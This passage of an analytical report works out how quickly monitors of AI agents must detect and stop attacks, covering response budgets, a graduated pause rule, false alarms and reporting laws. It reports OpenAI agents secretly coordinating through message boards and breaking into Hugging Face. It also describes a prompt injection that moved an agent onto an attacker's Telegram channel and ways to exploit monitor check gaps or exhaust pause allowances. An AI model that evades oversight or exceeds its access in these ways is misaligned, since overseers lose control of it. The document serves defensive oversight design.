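Nagaraj and Lee expect companies to do too little even without this competition, because a company that prevents an infection pays the whole cost itself but also protects everyone it might have infected. In their model, the shortfall is largest for the companies with the most connections. Each company's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so a joint promise to do better would not change their incentives. A compulsory minimum would change them and also remove the advantage of dropping the delay.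 The US rule that Knight Capital broke sets such a minimum.

Such a rule works only on the platforms it covers. Reid and colleagues describe how an outsider can persuade an agent to continue a conversation elsewhere, where the original platform's delays and limits don't apply. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this by planting an instruction that made an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker over Telegram. Reid and colleagues recommend preventing this by letting agents connect only to services on an approved list, but then an agent can't use a new supplier's service until somebody adds it.

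## Response times required for different attacks

To work out how quickly guardians must detect an attack, an operator can take the time until the attack causes harm and subtract the time needed to agree on a response and carry it out. If the monitors need longer than that, the operator has to speed up the decision, slow down the attack or prevent it altogether.

The time to agree and act depends mostly on who decides. The budgets below allow one second for a guardian that acts alone, seven seconds for a group that votes, and 20 minutes for a person, as in ALIGN's sketch of human oversight. A vote with reasons normally takes about two seconds, but one false guardian can add a five-second wait. The 20 minutes for a person is optimistic, since OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests on 19 July.

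### Budgets for five kinds of attack

The table gives two rows to network intrusions because their speeds differ so much.

| Attack | Time to harm | Left for detection if one guardian acts | Left for detection after a vote | Does a human decision fit? | May one guardian act alone? | Does only prevention work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway trading agent | 20 seconds | 19 seconds | 13 seconds | No | Yes | No |
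| Instruction spreading between agents | 66 seconds | 65 seconds | 59 seconds | No | Yes, against a single agent | No |
| AI-run network intrusion, fastest | 27 seconds | 26 seconds | 20 seconds | No | Yes, on an ordinary computer | No |
| AI-run network intrusion, average | 29 minutes | 29 minutes | 29 minutes | Barely, with 9 minutes left | Yes, on an ordinary computer | No |
| Slow unauthorised coordination | 59 days | 59 days | 59 days | Yes | No need | No |
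| Single irreversible act | None | None | None | No | It would be too late | Yes |

The trading figures come from Nagaraj and Lee's example, where detection takes 3.5 seconds on average, which fits the time budget even with a vote. But an attacker who misbehaves for two seconds and then stops leaves only two seconds of evidence, and with evidence that faint, the guardian would have to check every 0.057 seconds. Knight Capital's faulty program would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second, so it needed a hard limit on orders, as in the last row.

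For the spreading instruction, the table assumes that the number of infected agents doubles every ten seconds and that the operator can tolerate 100 of them. If the agents read their messages only every half hour, reaching 100 takes more than three hours, which is enough time for a person to decide how to respond.

The intrusion rows are based on CrowdStrike's breakout times for criminal groups, which mostly describe attacks led by people, and on the assumption that a countermeasure works as soon as the guardian orders it. If an account's login tokens stay valid for an hour, disabling the account would be too slow even against the average intruder, so the guardian would also have to isolate the computer.

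OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 59 days after they left the first message for each other. Preventing their unauthorised internet access would have required a response within 14 days, which is still plenty of time for a human decision. The agents were much quicker the second time, with only about two and a half days between their new message board and the break-in, according to the event list published by OpenAI. A weekly review of the server's logs would have come in time for the first message board but possibly not for the second.

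A single irreversible act has no budget unless the operator creates one with a compulsory delay.

### Why meeting the budget on average is not enough

An attack can succeed much sooner than the average time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a paper on how long AI systems can safely run without human intervention, explains that when drift toward a limit is steady, random fluctuations make the individual times to reach it vary more without changing the average.

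Suppose that the trading agent's leverage also fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units over one second. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, about one attack in nine would then succeed before a vote stopped it, even though detection and voting together take, on average, about half of the 20 seconds available. This is because some attacks reach the limit early and the guardians notice some attacks late. If one guardian acted alone within a second of the alarm, only about one in 200 would succeed.

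A firm that faced 20 such attacks a year would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one succeeding if its guardians always voted before acting, and about a 10 percent chance if one guardian could act alone. To keep any one attack's chance of success to 1 percent, the guardians would have to stop it within about seven seconds of its start.

Attackers can also look for long gaps between checks. If ten guardians each check an agent once a second on average, at random times, the longest gap in a day is about 1.4 seconds. If each guardian instead has a regular slot and shifts each check slightly at random within it, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, every gap stays below 0.2 seconds.

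An operator should therefore judge its rehearsals by the slowest responses. If an attacker can choose when to strike, the operator should compare those responses with the fastest known attacks. Otherwise, that comparison may be too strict, because the slowest responses and the fastest attacks rarely coincide by chance.

### A graduated response

The budgets suggest a rule that gives guardians more authority over actions they can easily undo:

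1. One guardian may immediately pause a single agent, or hold one of its actions, for up to 30 seconds.
2. A quorum may extend the pause or apply it to more agents. If the quorum has not agreed after 30 seconds, the pause ends and a person receives the alert.
3. A person must approve anything that is hard to undo or would stop a large part of the operation.
4. No agent may carry out a seriously harmful irreversible act without prior approval or a compulsory delay.

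A thirty-second pause is more than four times as long as the allowance for a vote, so it should outlast even a slow vote. When an instruction is spreading, a guardian can isolate the first agent it catches while the quorum decides whether to block the instruction everywhere. In an average intrusion, the quorum can keep a computer isolated until a person has looked at the evidence.

*Agentic RDZ* (2026) measured how much time a simple first response can save in a system that must stop radio transmissions from interfering with a simulated satellite receiver. Over ten trials, an AI agent took a median of 74 seconds to detect the interference, choose a response, carry it out and check the result. Choosing a prepared response without a language model took 0.14 milliseconds, and the design allowed 200 milliseconds for sensing and acting. However, instruments can measure radio interference directly,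 which is rarely true of theft or deception by an agent.

The pause also has to last until somebody has repaired the damage. *AIR* (2026) tested automated incident response for AI agents and found that checking for trouble took a small fraction of the running time. Responding, which included undoing the agent's changes, typically took about as long as the agent's task. For a 20-minute task, the quorum would have to extend the 30-second pause to roughly 20 minutes.

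Guardians that all measure the same number could avoid a separate vote by pooling their readings. If they use the median, a minority of false guardians can't move the result far. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that this makes detection about 57 percent slower than using the average. In the trading example, detection would take about 5.5 seconds, which is still much quicker than detecting the attack and then voting.

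### False alarms and deliberate provocation

*SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a statistical monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule within its next few steps. The monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations and gave 3.7 steps of warning, but flagged 11.8 percent of harmless runs. A language model used as a judge caught 52.6 percent of violations and flagged 38.2 percent of harmless runs. For an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, 3.7 steps of warning last less than six seconds. One guardian could pause the agent in that time, but a vote that takes seven seconds would finish too late.

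At the statistical monitor's false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless tasks a day would lead to 1,180 pauses. If a vote cleared each pause in seven seconds, the agents would lose a little over two hours in total, which is trivial across 10,000 tasks. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each pause instead, the reviews would take 98 hours a day.

The rule therefore works only if the quorum clears nearly all false alarms by itself. If it wrongly confirms one in a hundred, people must review about 12 cases a day. If the guardians share a blind spot and confirm half of them, people must review 590 cases a day, which takes 49 hours of work. Some pauses also do harm within seconds, for example when a trading agent has bought one investment but not yet sold another to balance the risk. The operator should decide in advance whether such an agent may finish the trade.

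An attacker could deliberately provoke false alarms, perhaps by sending an agent messages that look like planted instructions. If each message triggered a seven-second pause, sending one every ten seconds would stop the agent 70 percent of the time. The operator could allow only a few pauses an hour and require a vote before any more. But the attacker could then use up those pauses before beginning the real attack. In the trading example, this would raise the attack's chance of success from about one in 200 to one in nine.

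After repeated alarms, it would be safer to let the agent continue with fewer permissions, such as a lower trading limit, until a person finds the source of the messages. This would still disrupt honest work, but less than repeated pauses would, and the attacker could do less damage with the agent.

As an exception, pausing a guardian should require a quorum, and a backup should take over the guardian's work first. If one guardian could pause another on its own, an attacker might trick it into removing the guardian that was about to raise the alarm.

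### OpenAI's response targets

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause applies to training runs and evaluations. The targets are meant to stop OpenAI's own models from misbehaving during development and do not cover agents that customers run.

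As OpenAI words it, the target runs from when a monitor detects something, so it excludes the delay before detection. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes newer monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the activity. This monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, and OpenAI requires it for its most capable training runs.

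The two half-hours add up to one hour, which is 180 times as long as the trading agent takes to cause harm. An hour is also too long for an average network intrusion, which would reach a second computer at about the time the first notification was due. A response within that hour also could not undo an irreversible act.

The targets could help considerably against slower attacks. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC. Even if staff had used the full hour, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the company's stored secrets. When coordination takes weeks, an hour makes almost no difference to the time available to respond, and the important part of the targets is the obligation to pause when the evidence remains unclear.

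OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond soon. Under the graduated rule, a guardian would pause the evaluation as soon as it raised the alert, and staff would use the hour to decide whether to resume. Pausing most evaluations costs little, but pausing a large training run is more expensive because thousands of chips may sit idle, so OpenAI has a better reason to ask a person before pausing one.

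### Legal reporting deadlines

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers of the most powerful AI models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a state office. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

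California's SB 53, which is already in force, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains.

The reporting deadlines are meant to keep governments informed about emerging dangers, so it would be unfair to judge them as a defence against attacks that last seconds or minutes. Of the five kinds of attack, they could realistically affect only slow coordination. Suppose OpenAI had recognised a reportable incident on 27 June, when staff traced an alarm to agents exchanging messages through a server. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired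 on 12 July, the day after the break-in.

Neither law would probably have required a report in June. Most of New York's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

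Even a prompt report might not have warned Hugging Face. New York's office can choose to pass reports to other government bodies, but the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2028.
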